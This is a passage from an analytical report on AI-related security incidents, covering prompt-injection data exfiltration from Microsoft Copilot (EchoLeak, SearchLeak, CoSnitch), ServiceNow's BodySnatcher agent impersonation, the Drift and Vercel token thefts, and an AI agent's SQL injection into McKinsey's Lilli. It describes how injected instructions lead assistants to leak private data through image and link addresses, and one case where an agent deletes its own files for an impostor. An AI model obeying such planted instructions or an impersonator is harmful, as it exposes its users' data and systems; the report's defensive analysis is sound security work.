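Varonis had already used SearchLeak's entry point, instructions inside a link, against the consumer version of Copilot in a flaw it named Reprompt, and was surprised that the method also worked on the business product. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a third success with the method. Researchers asked the consumer Copilot why a link could not run a prompt automatically, and its explanation of the protections included an undocumented setting that made this possible.

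Allowing requests only to permitted domains is generally a weak protection, because it limits only where the first request goes. Willison's *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"* collects other examples. The email product Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, so an attacker could submit stolen emails to a form. Salesforce's list of permitted domains still included one whose registration had lapsed, and researchers registered it. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact Anthropic's servers, where an attacker with an account could collect a victim's files.

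Blocking images altogether may only lead attackers to use another route. Tenable found another way to get data out of Gemini after Google had stopped it from displaying such images. In Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent could email its own user without approval, and the images in that email loaded when the user opened it, so a policy that covered only the chat window would not have blocked them.

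In the leaks through images, links and fetched pages, the model composes a web address that contains private data, and other software then requests it. A broader rule could target this shared pattern. Anthropic applied such a rule to Claude's tool for opening web pages, allowing it to open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned. This was much better than a list of bad addresses, and it prevented an attacker from having Claude add a secret to an address and visit it. But the rule had an exception that let the tool follow links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul exploited this by building a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and getting Claude to spell out a user's name by following them one at a time. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

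Willison objects to the piecemeal approach because 99% is "a failing grade" in security, where attackers will keep looking for the remaining 1%. The record since 2025 supports him, at least when the attackers are researchers with time and skill. The approach does have advantages. EchoLeak had to get past several defences in a row, which is harder than getting past one, and the fix reached every customer at once because Microsoft runs the service. Researchers also found these flaws before any known criminal use. But a shared service exposes all its customers until the fix arrives, which took about four months for EchoLeak, about five for GeminiJack and eight for CoSnitch.

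### Which fixes would have stopped EchoLeak

Reddy and Gujral rate eight defences against the steps of the attack. Their ratings are predictions, and several are disputable. They state in their limitations section that they ran no experiments, although they mention "our tests" at one point in the article.

**Marking outside text.** They suggest putting tags around emails from outside and telling the model never to follow instructions inside them. This would target the step where the email got past the classifier, and it might have worked. But David C's objection to such labels applies here too, and Microsoft acknowledges the same limit in Spotlighting, its own version of the technique.

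**Keeping outside text out of internal answers** would mean that Copilot searches only internal sources unless the employee asks for outside ones. This would have stopped EchoLeak at retrieval, because the claims handler's question about leave would not have brought in a stranger's email. Reddy and Gujral say in their text that EchoLeak then "fails by design", but in their table they mark the same defence as failing against zero-click theft. The text is more convincing, because Copilot can't follow instructions in an email it never retrieves. SearchLeak would still have worked, since its instructions arrived as the employee's own search.

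**Checking the output.** Software would allow only a safe set of formats in the output and remove everything else. A filter that recognized every way of writing a link would have stopped both the clickable and image versions of EchoLeak. Based on SearchLeak, Varonis adds that the check must happen before the browser displays anything.

Reddy and Gujral expect a list of permitted domains, or a tighter content security policy, to stop the relay, but EchoLeak went through a domain that was already on such a list. Microsoft could have replaced the entry for all Teams servers with the exact names of the few that Copilot needs, but this would have helped only if the new list had left out the preview service.

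With **signed images**, a server would attach a cryptographic signature to each image address it approves, and the browser would load images only through a proxy that checks the signature. Copilot could not forge a signature, so this would have blocked the attack at the image load, whichever domain the attacker used. It should also have stopped SearchLeak. It would not work if the server signed every address Copilot produced, and it would not cover ordinary links or two of ReLeak's three exfiltration routes.

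**Human approval** would require Copilot to ask the user before contacting an outside address. Reddy and Gujral rate this defense highly, but in EchoLeak the approval request would have named a Microsoft Teams server, so the claims handler would have had little reason to refuse.

**Monitoring outgoing data.** They expect monitoring to fail against zero-click theft, and CoSnitch is evidence for this. Varonis encoded the stolen text before sending it, which helps the text get past software that scans for passwords or personal details.

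Microsoft now advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to combine several defences. Some of these would disrupt the insurer's work much more than others. The insurer would lose little if Copilot's answers contained no outside images or links. Keeping customers' emails out of Copilot's searches would protect the insurer from more attacks, but handling a claim often means comparing what a customer wrote with what the policy covers. Once the claims handler asks Copilot to do that, the customer's text and the insurer's files are in the same context again. Preventing the text from directing the model at that point requires redesigning the system to separate instructions from data.

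## BodySnatcher: impersonating staff to ServiceNow's AI agents

BodySnatcher, a flaw in the business software platform ServiceNow, let an attacker who knew an administrator's email address pose as that administrator. The attacker could then start an AI agent in the administrator's name and have it create a lasting account with full control of the platform. This gave an outsider far more power than EchoLeak did, and it didn't involve misleading a model, whereas EchoLeak relied on planted instructions that a model treated as its user's.

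Companies use ServiceNow to run their IT support and other internal services. ServiceNow's customers include 85% of the Fortune 500, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovered in ServiceNow Could Lead to Full System Compromise* (2026). Aaron Costello, head of research at the software security firm AppOmni, reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later, ServiceNow patched most of the systems it hosts and sent updates to customers who host their own.

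ServiceNow published the flaw as CVE-2025-12420 on 12 January 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10, although a UAE Cyber Security Council alert posted by Abu Dhabi's financial centre gives 9.8. The Stack reports that ServiceNow told Costello it had delayed publication to give customers with their own servers time to patch.

ServiceNow knew of no attacks at the time of disclosure, and CISA recorded no exploitation two days later. This is only moderately reassuring, because an attacker's actions would have appeared under a real administrator's name. In June 2026, *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a separate flaw in the platform had apparently given outsiders access to customer data.

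### How ServiceNow identifies a user on Slack or Teams

BodySnatcher began with Virtual Agent, an older ServiceNow product that is a conventional chatbot rather than an AI agent. It matches an employee's message to a fixed workflow called a topic, such as filing a support ticket, and can take only the steps a developer wrote into that topic. Staff can also use it from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow, because those programs pass messages to it through a web interface, the Virtual Agent API.

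The API must determine which program sent a message and which employee wrote it. The program identifies itself with a secret that works like a password. To identify the employee, ServiceNow can use "auto-linking", which looks for an account with the email address given with the message. The rest of the conversation runs with that account's permissions.

Matching people by email address is reasonable for Slack and Teams because the employee has already signed in there. In the sample script in ServiceNow's *Account linking in pre-built messaging integrations*, the address comes from the messaging service's own response. ServiceNow relies on the Slack or Teams login, so staff don't have to log in again.

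This only works if the program sending the request is trustworthy. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, explains in a guide to the API that ServiceNow authenticates the program and then links the request to a user by the email address it contains. Anyone who can pass as the program can therefore impersonate an employee by supplying that employee's email address.

### One secret for every customer

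ServiceNow later extended the chatbot so it could run AI agents, and added connections through which outside agents could send requests. These connections had two weaknesses.

The connections came with the same secret on every customer's platform, and it never changed. Anyone who learned it from one company's system could use it against any other company where the connections were active. The connections also required only an email address as proof of identity from any sender who had the secret.

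Together, the two weaknesses let an attacker impersonate anyone at any affected company, but each was much less dangerous alone. An attacker with only the secret could reach the chatbot but remained an anonymous outsider. With a separate secret for each customer, an attacker would have had to steal the right one before the email address was of any use.

Suppose a hospital requires staff to sign in through one central login service (single sign-on) and confirm each login with a code from their phone (a form of multi-factor authentication). Both checks happen at login, but the attacker's request used a channel meant for people who had already logged in somewhere else. It therefore bypassed the hospital's login service, and the administrator was never prompted for a code. Stronger passwords or stricter login rules would not have stopped it.

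Fixed secrets of this kind are common in agent software. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers that found 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. Unlike ServiceNow's, most of those keys presumably differ from one customer to the next.

Costello considers the impersonation by itself a fairly minor risk. The chatbot could run only its fixed topics, and it sent its replies to a preset address that the attacker couldn't read. The best use he found was to message the IT support desk in the administrator's name, asking for an account for a new contractor. But the risk depended on which topics each customer had built. A hospital with a topic that granted access to patient records would have faced a greater risk.

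### What the agent added

The official interface for outside agents required a ServiceNow account, but Costello found that it only repackaged each request and put it in the chatbot's queue, where an internal topic started the agent. An attacker could call that topic directly through the older API and skip the login. Customers were unlikely to notice, since ServiceNow blocked them from opening the topic in its design tool.

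An agent could run without being deployed to a chat channel, as long as it was switched on and the user calling it had permission. Until then, people who worked with the platform had generally thought that an agent could run only in a channel where someone had deployed it.

ServiceNow's AI product also came with an example agent that could create a record in any table of the customer's database. User accounts and administrator rights are records in tables, so this agent could create an administrator. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, an agent by default takes on the identity and roles of whoever calls it. The example agent used the privileges of the administrator it appeared to be serving, whereas in the confused deputy problem an attacker exploits a program's own excess privileges.

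In his demonstration, Costello posed as an administrator and asked the agent in plain English to create a user and then give that user administrator rights. He put both tasks in one message because the second needed the new user's ID number. He couldn't see that number, since the replies went elsewhere, but the agent could carry it over from the first task. He then set a password through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logged in.

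If an attacker had created an account this way before ServiceNow patched the flaw in October 2025, the patch would not have removed the account. The customer would have had to find and delete it.

The tool that created records was in "supervised" mode, which requires a person's approval before each action and which ServiceNow recommends for sensitive tasks. The agent asked for approval twice, but it asked the user in the conversation, who was the attacker. Costello never saw the requests, but he waited a few seconds each time and then sent a message telling the agent to go ahead.

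A human approval step protects against an agent that misunderstands its user, but not against an impostor, who can give the approval. *Agent Authenticator* lists a more general problem, that nothing ties an action to the person who authorised it, among four causes of agent incidents. If the platform had sent the approval request to the real administrator's phone, the attacker could not have approved it, and she would have learned that someone was using her name.

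### An old flaw with worse consequences

Very similar authentication flaws also occur in software without AI agents. *AuraForge* (2026) describes one in Sentry, a service that companies use to monitor software errors. When someone first signed in to Sentry through a company's login service, Sentry offered to link that login to the existing account with the same email address. Before linking them, the code should have checked that the person confirming the link owned the account, but it checked only that the account existed. When AI coding agents wrote the same feature, four of their solutions also omitted the ownership check, and Sentry's own test caught none of them.

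ServiceNow had made a known kind of mistake that did not depend on AI, and its engineers could have fixed it with known methods. The agent made the mistake more useful to an attacker. An impostor who could previously start only a few fixed workflows could now describe almost any change to the database and have the agent work out the steps. The impersonation had been awkward to exploit because the attacker got no replies, but that hardly mattered once the agent could finish a task alone.

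The official record describes impersonation but classifies the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which fits the example agent better than the login. Impersonation was the more basic problem, since outsiders could not have exploited the agent without posing as staff.

AppOmni, which sells a product that protects ServiceNow's agents, calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. EchoLeak received the same severity score, but BodySnatcher could have done more damage. It could give an attacker control of the whole platform, including the power to change records and lock people out, whereas EchoLeak could only copy data.

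Agents built on other platforms can be poorly guarded too. Microsoft (2026) reports that it repeatedly finds organisations whose agents, built with its Copilot Studio tool, can be used without logging in. Costello also warns that customers who write their own connections to ServiceNow could repeat its mistakes, and ServiceNow would not fix those.

### Why better model training would not have helped

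Costello's message reached the agent as an instruction from an account entitled to give it, so a model that ignored every command injected through emails and documents would still have followed it. The model might have treated the request as suspicious, but administrators routinely create accounts, and a model that refused such requests would be of little use to them.

Costello had found a true injection attack on the same platform earlier in 2025. An employee with few privileges could hide instructions in a data field, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. When an agent working for a more senior colleague read the field, it could follow the instructions and recruit more powerful agents. This worked even with ServiceNow's injection protection on. ServiceNow said the agents were behaving as designed and clarified its documentation.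 A model better at telling data from instructions would have reduced the risk of this attack, whereas BodySnatcher required a fix to the login.

A third problem is that some systems leave the identity check to the model. In an experiment described in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher changed their display name on the chat service Discord to match that of an agent's owner. In the channel where they had been talking, the agent detected the change by comparing user ID numbers. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of its earlier suspicions. There, the agent relied on the display name and the tone of the messages, and deleted its own memory and configuration files on request. Better training might make such an agent check more consistently, but ordinary code can compare ID numbers every time.

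*aiAuthZ* (2026) examines 11 agent incidents and classes seven as failures of identity or authorisation that software around the model could prevent. That category includes injection attacks in which an agent trusted a malicious document, so the count doesn't show that impersonation is more common than injection.

### Closing the gaps

ServiceNow and AppOmni between them offer several remedies, each aimed at a different part of the attack:

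| Measure | Weakness it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the shared secret | One secret worked on every customer's platform | Someone may steal the new secret |
| Require a second factor when linking accounts | An email address counted as proof of identity | Connections where nobody has set it up |
| Remove the example agent | Every customer had an agent that could create any record | Customers can build a similar one |
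| Approve agents before deployment | Powerful agents went live without review | Agents that came with the product, if the review skips them |
| Switch off unused agents | An agent could run without being deployed | Agents in regular use |
| Limit the roles an agent inherits | An agent called by an administrator got all her roles | Agents with their own accounts |

ServiceNow first responded by replacing the secret and removing the example agent. These steps stopped Costello's attack, but he calls them "point-in-time fixes" because neither prevents another connection from accepting an email address as proof of identity.

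Requiring a second factor when accounts are linked would have given more protection. The attacker would have needed the administrator's phone as well as her email address, so the attack would have failed before it reached any agent. A second factor would also still protect a customer whose secret had leaked. Costello notes that changing the setting isn't enough, because the script that links the accounts must also carry out the check. A customer who changes only the setting could wrongly believe it is protected.

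The last measure in the table is role masking. Victor Chen dates its release to December 2025 and says administrators must configure it. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* explains that the agent keeps only the caller's roles that are also on the agent's permitted list. An agent that updates support tickets therefore need not have administrator rights, even when an administrator calls it. Leaving the administrator role off the example agent's list would probably have stopped the demonstration. Restricting who may call an agent, which ServiceNow now does by default on new systems, would not have helped, because the attacker appeared to be someone with permission.

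Switching off unused agents matters because the example agent was dangerous even at companies that had never used it. Two surveys, both paid for by security vendors, suggest that few organisations do this reliably. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey on unknown agents, only 21% of organisations had a formal process for retiring agents. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) describes a survey of 202 IT and security leaders in which 30% of agent pilots had been paused or abandoned, and most of those still had working credentials. In the same survey, 47% of organisations could not reliably list their agents.

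ServiceNow's management tool flags agents unused for 90 days. This is a sensible way to find forgotten projects, but it would leave a newly installed example agent available to an attacker for three months. Costello gave stricter advice to The Stack, saying that organisations should keep an inventory of every agent and what it can do, and regularly remove any that are more powerful than they need. Under that rule, a hospital could have switched off the example agent on the day it was installed.

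## Stolen access tokens: the Salesloft Drift and Vercel breaches

Researchers discovered EchoLeak and BodySnatcher, and there is no evidence that criminals used either. But in the Salesloft breach in 2025 and the Vercel breach in 2026, attackers broke into a company that made an AI product and stole access tokens it stored for its users. They didn't need to deceive a model, because the tokens worked for anyone who had them.

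Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors and collect sales leads. Its maker, Salesloft, stored tokens that connected Drift to customers' records in Salesforce, a system for managing sales and support. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a group Google calls UNC6395 used these tokens from at least 8 to 18 August 2025 to export data. Larsen told the news site CyberScoop (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*) that Google knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce spoke of "a small number of customers".

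### How the attackers got Drift's tokens

The attackers broke in months before the theft. Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, and published Mandiant's findings on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. Between March and June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where its developers keep their code. They downloaded code, added a guest user, set up automated workflows and looked for stored secrets. They then entered Drift's Amazon cloud (AWS) environment and took the access tokens for customers' connections to Drift.

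Nobody has publicly explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account. CyberScoop pointed this out in September 2025, and the final summary from Mandiant, which investigated Salesloft's systems, did not explain it either. The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, suggests that the attackers obtained the tokens through phishing or other deception. Phishing could explain the GitHub access, but Mandiant traced the tokens to Drift's cloud environment.

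ServiceNow had given all its customers the same secret. Drift's customers had separate tokens, but this gave them little protection because Salesloft held all the tokens. Tyler McLellan, an analyst at Google, told CyberScoop that one token stolen from Salesloft let the attackers reach the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. The attackers then automated the theft with a script.

### Five days in Cloudflare's records

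Cloudflare (2025), which provides security and network services for websites, published the most detailed account from a victim. It used Drift on its website and kept its customer support cases in Salesforce.

The attackers logged in with Drift's credential late on 12 August and listed the types of record available. Over the next two days they counted the accounts, contacts and users, and studied how the support cases were organised. They also looked up how much data Salesforce would let them request, which Cloudflare believes helped them avoid detection. After a break of nearly two days, they returned on 16 August and counted the cases.

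The next day the attackers switched to a different server and exported the text of the cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds. Twenty-four seconds later they deleted the export job to hide what they had done, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. Larsen and colleagues report that the group deleted query jobs but left the logs intact, so other victims could check what it had taken.

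Customers sometimes paste passwords, keys or technical logs into support cases, even when nobody has asked for them. Google believes such credentials were the group's main target. After copying the data, the attackers searched it for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Cloudflare searched the same cases and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all, although it saw no suspicious use of them.

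The group may have started trying stolen credentials almost at once. On 9 August, three days before it entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account, it tested a token belonging to a Cloudflare customer. The token was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where it came from, but suggests it may have come from another Drift victim.

In late August, Mandiant had not seen the attackers use the stolen credentials elsewhere, but it was too early for this to be very reassuring. One Drift victim was Gainsight, which makes software for managing customer relationships, and attackers later used Gainsight's connections to reach data in Salesforce. Google said over 200 Salesforce accounts were potentially affected, according to TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies*. TechRadar traces this attack to the Drift breach, and an executive quoted in Security Boulevard's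 *Salesforce* (2025) compares the sequence to a Russian nesting doll. The link is plausible but less certain than the breaches themselves, because it seems to rest mainly on the attackers' claims.

### Who was affected

Drift could also connect to email. On 9 August the attackers used tokens from this feature to read mail in what Google calls a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could reach only the mailboxes connected to Drift.

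Salesloft at first told customers that the incident affected only those who had linked Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. A company that trusted the earlier notice could have left its other connections open for more than a week.

The case of Elastic, a search and security software company, shows why the correction mattered. Elastic investigated even though nobody had told it that it was affected, and found that its Salesforce records were untouched but the email connection had exposed one mailbox. By contrast, Zscaler, another security firm, reported that the attackers had reached business contact details and some other information in its Salesforce account.

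Sophos used Drift but had never connected it to Salesforce, which greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data (Sophos, 2025). Sophos's statement also covers the security firm Secureworks, which had shut down Drift and all its connections in April 2025.

OneDigital Investment Advisors, a US firm that advises on more than $151 billion of client assets, lost much more sensitive data. OneDigital's *Notice of Data Event* (2026) tells clients that someone may have copied their information from Salesforce between 12 and 18 August. PLANSPONSOR's *OneDigital Latest to Warn Clients of Salesforce Data Breach* (2026) reports that the data included names and Social Security numbers. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notifications* (2026) lists 28,414 people affected.

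Salesforce warned OneDigital on 22 August 2025, but the firm did not write to clients until 8 April 2026, more than seven months later. It blames the delay on a long review of the data. In its filing in Maine, it gave the discovery date as 22 December, which may be when the review first identified personal information. Until the firm wrote to them, clients didn't know about the theft and could not take precautions.

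In its letter, OneDigital also calls Salesloft a "former" supplier but doesn't say when the relationship ended. If that was before August 2025, the connection stayed active after the contract ended, and shutting it down as Secureworks did would have prevented the loss.

A financial firm that did not use Drift could still be exposed through its suppliers. FINRA knew of several affected suppliers to its member firms and warned that criminals could use the stolen contact details to deceive staff at those firms.

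### Vercel: one employee's "Allow All"

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. The attack on Vercel began at Context.ai, a small company that Vercel had never hired. In June 2025, Context.ai had released AI Office Suite, whose agents made presentations, documents and spreadsheets. One feature let the agents act in a user's other applications, which required Context.ai to have access tokens for those applications.

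Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) explains that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's Google settings appear to have allowed. This gave Context.ai access to the employee's work account, although Vercel had no contract with Context.ai and had presumably never reviewed its security.

The attackers got into Context.ai's AWS environment and probably took tokens belonging to some of its users. According to Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), they had earlier infected a Context.ai employee's computer with Lumma Stealer, a program that steals saved passwords and tokens. The employee had reportedly downloaded cheating software for the game Roblox.

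According to Vercel (2026), the attackers then took over the employee's Google account and used it to enter the same person's Vercel account. From there they moved into Vercel's internal systems and read customers' environment variables, which are settings a website needs to run. These often include database passwords and keys for payment services.

Customers could mark an environment variable as sensitive, which prevented anyone from reading its value after it was saved. The attackers read only variables without this mark. Vercel encrypted those too, but its systems could decrypt them, and the attackers had gained enough access to do so. Trend Micro notes that new variables were non-sensitive by default. It estimates that a typical project has 10 to 30 variables, so a company with 50 projects might store 500 to 1,500 credentials with Vercel.

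Vercel says the attack affected a "limited subset" of customers and later found a few more accounts, but it has not published a total. It also found a small number of compromised accounts that appeared unrelated to the attack. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

Trend Micro originally reported that the Vercel attack began around June 2024, and other articles may still repeat that date. On 21 April 2026, two days after Vercel disclosed the breach, Trend Micro corrected the start date to February 2026 and cut its estimate of the attack's length from 22 months to about two.

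The two companies' statements support the correction. AI Office Suite didn't exist until June 2025, so no Vercel employee could have given it access a year earlier. Context.ai found the intruder in its systems in March 2026 and says the tokens were stolen before it shut those systems down. The February date for the infected computer is less certain, because neither company mentions it and Trend Micro relies on other investigators for it. Vercel gives no date for the first compromise.

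### Who granted the access, and who could have noticed

| | Drift | Vercel |
|---|---|---|
| Who granted access | Administrators at each customer | One employee |
| What the access covered | Salesforce records and some mailboxes | The employee's Google work account |
| Who stored the tokens | Salesloft | Context.ai |
| When attackers used them | 8 to 18 August 2025, at least | From March 2026, according to Trend Micro |
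| Who discovered the token theft | Salesloft | Context.ai, using information from Vercel |

Drift's customers gave it too much access to Salesforce. A chat agent on Cloudflare's website needed to pass on a visitor's question and contact details, but its credential could also list Cloudflare's users and export the text of every support case. A rule against unapproved software would not have helped these customers, because they had connected Drift to Salesforce deliberately.

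The "Allow All" grant covered only one employee, but the access it gave was even broader. It also gave the attackers a way into Vercel's systems, a risk the employee probably didn't consider when signing up for a slide-making tool.

Neither Salesloft nor Context.ai has published how long its tokens were supposed to last. Drift's included refresh tokens, so a thief could keep access after any single access token expired. Trend Micro points out that such access also survives a password change, so resetting an employee's password after a suspicious login, as many companies would, would not lock the thief out.

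Salesloft had the best chance to stop the Drift theft early, because the attackers were in its GitHub account for months and had added a guest user that an administrator could have found. Its customers had less time, but Drift normally connected from a known set of internet addresses, so a login from any other address was a very clear warning sign. The attackers logged in to Cloudflare's account from such an address almost five days before the export, but Cloudflare learned of the breach only when Salesforce and Salesloft told it on 23 August. Cloudflare says that logs of traffic between two outside services can be difficult to collect.

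After noticing the intrusion, Context.ai hired the security firm CrowdStrike in March, warned one customer and closed the affected systems. It did not realise until April that the attackers had probably taken users' tokens too. Closing a server does not cancel tokens already copied from it. If Context.ai had assumed in March that every stored token was stolen, it could have warned users to revoke their grants and perhaps prevented some of the damage at Vercel.

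Vercel's administrators could also have found the connection, because Google Workspace lists the outside applications that employees have authorised. Trend Micro recommends checking this list for applications that have broad access and come from companies with no business relationship to the organisation, and Context.ai's tool met both conditions.

A Vercel customer, Andrey Zagoruiko, said OpenAI told him on 10 April that one of his keys had leaked, nine days before Vercel's disclosure. He said he had stored the key only on Vercel, so the alert may have been another warning of the breach. This is one person's account and doesn't show that Vercel knew about the breach by then. But a customer who gets such an alert should replace the key immediately and ask the hosting company to investigate.

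### Which responses would have helped

**Revoking the tokens.** On 20 August 2025 Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Google says this stopped the attacks, but the last reported theft was on 18 August, and Cloudflare's data had been stolen by 17 August. Revocation probably protected companies that the attackers had not yet reached or were still stealing from, but it could not recover data already taken.

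Salesloft could cancel its OAuth connections centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with their own API keys had to revoke those keys themselves, and any who missed the notice remained exposed.

Revoking tokens quickly also depends on knowing which suppliers a firm uses. When attackers compromised Gainsight, FINRA could contact the member firms that had listed it in a questionnaire about their suppliers, according to its *Cybersecurity Alert* on the breach. A bank with a similar list of its own connections could disconnect a compromised supplier the same day.

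Victims also had to replace every credential that appeared in the stolen data, because cancelling Drift's token did not disable, for example, a database password in a support case. Cloudflare wrote programs to search for likely secrets, and it now replaces credentials weekly for services connected to Salesforce.

Changing credentials weekly limits how long a stolen one works, but it might not have protected Cloudflare. The attackers took about four and a half days from their first login to the export, so a weekly change would have had roughly a two-in-three chance of falling within that time. They could also have moved faster, since the export took only minutes, or stolen the new credential if they were still in Drift's systems.

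After the Vercel breach, customers had to redeploy their sites as well as replace their keys. Trend Micro warns that older versions of a site keep using the old key until the customer redeploys them. The customer must also cancel the old key with the service that issued it, or the thief can still use it. Vercel adds that deleting a project, or even a whole account, does not make a stolen key safe.

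Restricting the IP addresses from which a token can be used is the defence with the best evidence behind it. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the attackers tried to use a stolen Drift token to access Okta's Salesforce account. Salesforce refused the connection because it came from an address that Okta had not approved. The block worked without anyone at Okta having to notice the attempt or react in time.

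The restriction is a feature of Salesforce, so this result doesn't depend on Okta's products. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) says that both suppliers had declared their address ranges before the attacks. Other customers could therefore have set up the same block for these connections. Okta also restricted its employees' access, which took considerable work, and it notes that many software suppliers don't offer such controls. The block wouldn't stop an attacker who used the token from inside the supplier's own cloud environment, because the address would look normal.

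Another solution is to tie the token to the software that requested it. DPoP, an extension to OAuth, does this by requiring the software to prove that it holds a cryptographic key each time it uses the token, so a copied token is useless by itself. This would have been a good defence against the Drift theft if Salesloft had kept the keys out of the attackers' reach. If it had stored them beside the tokens, the attackers could have taken both.

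**Approval of new applications.** If Vercel had required an administrator to approve new applications, the employee could not have granted "Allow All" alone. The administrator might have refused, or limited the tool to the files it needed. This is the most direct remedy for the Vercel breach because it could have stopped the attack before Context.ai held a token for the account.

Requiring administrator approval would have done little about Drift, which administrators had already approved. Trend Micro therefore suggests treating each connected application as a supplier, reviewing it regularly, and removing it if nobody has used it for 90 days. These reviews create work. Approvals also have to be quick enough that employees will use the process, because delays may push them towards worse habits, such as giving AI tools their passwords, as some workers in Okta's survey already did.

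Making stored settings sensitive by default would protect customers who forget to mark a secret as sensitive. The mark appears to have worked, since Vercel reports that the attackers read only variables without it, but customers had to remember to use it for each secret. The change would cause little inconvenience, because someone who needs to see an ordinary setting could still choose to make it readable.

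In April 2026 Trend Micro reported that Vercel had improved its controls but had not changed how it stores variables by default. Vercel's bulletin now mentions "stronger defaults" without explaining them, so customers should check how their variables are stored. A new default might not protect existing variables, and it can't hide secrets from an attacker who controls the website, because the site must read secrets such as its database password.

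Vercel also advises customers to use multi-factor authentication. This helps against stolen passwords, but it would not have stopped someone from using the token taken from Context.ai, because the employee had already logged in and approved the access.

### Was the AI incidental?

Arcade, which sells software for connecting agents to other systems, argues that the Vercel breach did not involve prompt injection or any flaw in a language model. It blames the much older practice of letting an outside company store many powerful, long-lasting tokens, which attackers can steal all at once. Arcade has a commercial interest in this argument, but its description of the breach is accurate.

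Many earlier breaches of this kind did not involve AI agents. Trend Micro lists the 2021 attack on Codecov, a software testing service, where attackers collected customers' environment variables for about two months. In 2023 attackers stole an employee's login session at CircleCI, which helps developers build and test software, and then took customers' secrets. The theft at Gainsight, which supplies ordinary business software, used the same method as the one at Salesloft.

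For Drift, the objection is mostly right. A simple contact form linked to Salesforce could have held the same token, and a thief could have used it to export the same records. McLellan described the attacks as opportunistic and aimed at any organisation that had connected Drift to Salesforce, so the attackers apparently had no special interest in AI.

The objection is weaker for Vercel. Context.ai held the employee's token because its agents were supposed to work in other applications for the user. A conventional program for making slides could have asked for access to a single file. An agent that finds its own material needs to search email and documents, and "Allow All" is the easiest way to give it what it might need. Agents therefore give employees a reason to grant broad access to companies their employers have never checked.

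It is unclear how much agents add to this problem. Investigators could compare the permissions employees grant to AI tools with those they grant to other software, and how often each kind of supplier loses its tokens. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, suspects that the attackers themselves used AI to work faster. He cites their speed and their knowledge of Vercel's systems, but skilled attackers with good scripts could have shown both without AI.

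## McKinsey's Lilli: an ordinary web flaw beneath an AI platform

An outsider could reach the database behind Lilli, the consultancy McKinsey's internal AI platform, without any credentials, whereas the thieves in the Drift and Vercel breaches needed stolen tokens. CodeWall, a security startup, tested Lilli with an AI agent on 28 February 2026 and published its findings on 9 March. The agent got in through SQL injection, a type of flaw much older than language models.

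McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023, and staff use it to ask questions, analyse documents and search the firm's research. According to National Technology News' *McKinsey AI hack exposes flaws in software*, 72% of the firm uses Lilli, which handles over half a million prompts a month. McKinsey advises large companies. If a bank hires it to plan a merger, for example, details of the plan could end up in Lilli's database, where the bank has no control over them.

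### How the agent got in

CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how the agent started with only a domain name and found public documentation for Lilli's programming interface. The documentation covered over 200 endpoints, which are addresses where the platform accepts requests from other software. Of these, 22 did not require a login. Some endpoints, such as the login page, have to be open, but one of the 22 saved employees' searches to the main database, and outsiders had no reason to use that endpoint.

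If a consultant searches for "hospital mergers", her browser sends the request in JSON, a format that pairs field names with values. The field name might be "search text" and the value "hospital mergers". The server then builds a command telling the database to store the value under that name. Parameterised queries, the usual protection against SQL injection, keep the value separate from the command.

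Lilli's code protected the values in this way but copied the field names straight into the command. Its developers may have assumed the names would always come from McKinsey's own web page. But anyone can write a request by hand and put part of a database command where the field name should be. Parameterised queries can't prevent this because they accept only values. The program should check each name against an allow-list, a fixed list of the names it expects, and refuse everything else.

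The agent noticed the flaw because the database's error messages repeated its field names exactly. Over the next 15 attempts, it used each error message to learn more about the command's structure, until the database returned live data.

CodeWall ran an automated scanner, OWASP ZAP, against Lilli and it found nothing. Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had also missed the flaw for more than two years. The security commentator Kiledjian explains in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* that most testing tools and methods concentrate on values rather than field names. But this doesn't excuse overlooking the missing login checks, which a tester could have found by sending a request to each documented endpoint without logging in.

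The agent also found that Lilli did not properly check whether a user was allowed to see a given record. Combining this weakness with the injection let the agent read individual employees' search histories.

CodeWall reported its findings to McKinsey on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the open endpoints the next day. Closing them kept outsiders from reaching the flaw, but a login requirement alone would have left it available to any employee or anyone with a stolen employee password. CodeWall says that before publishing, it confirmed McKinsey had fixed all the issues.

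### What the agent could reach, and what it took

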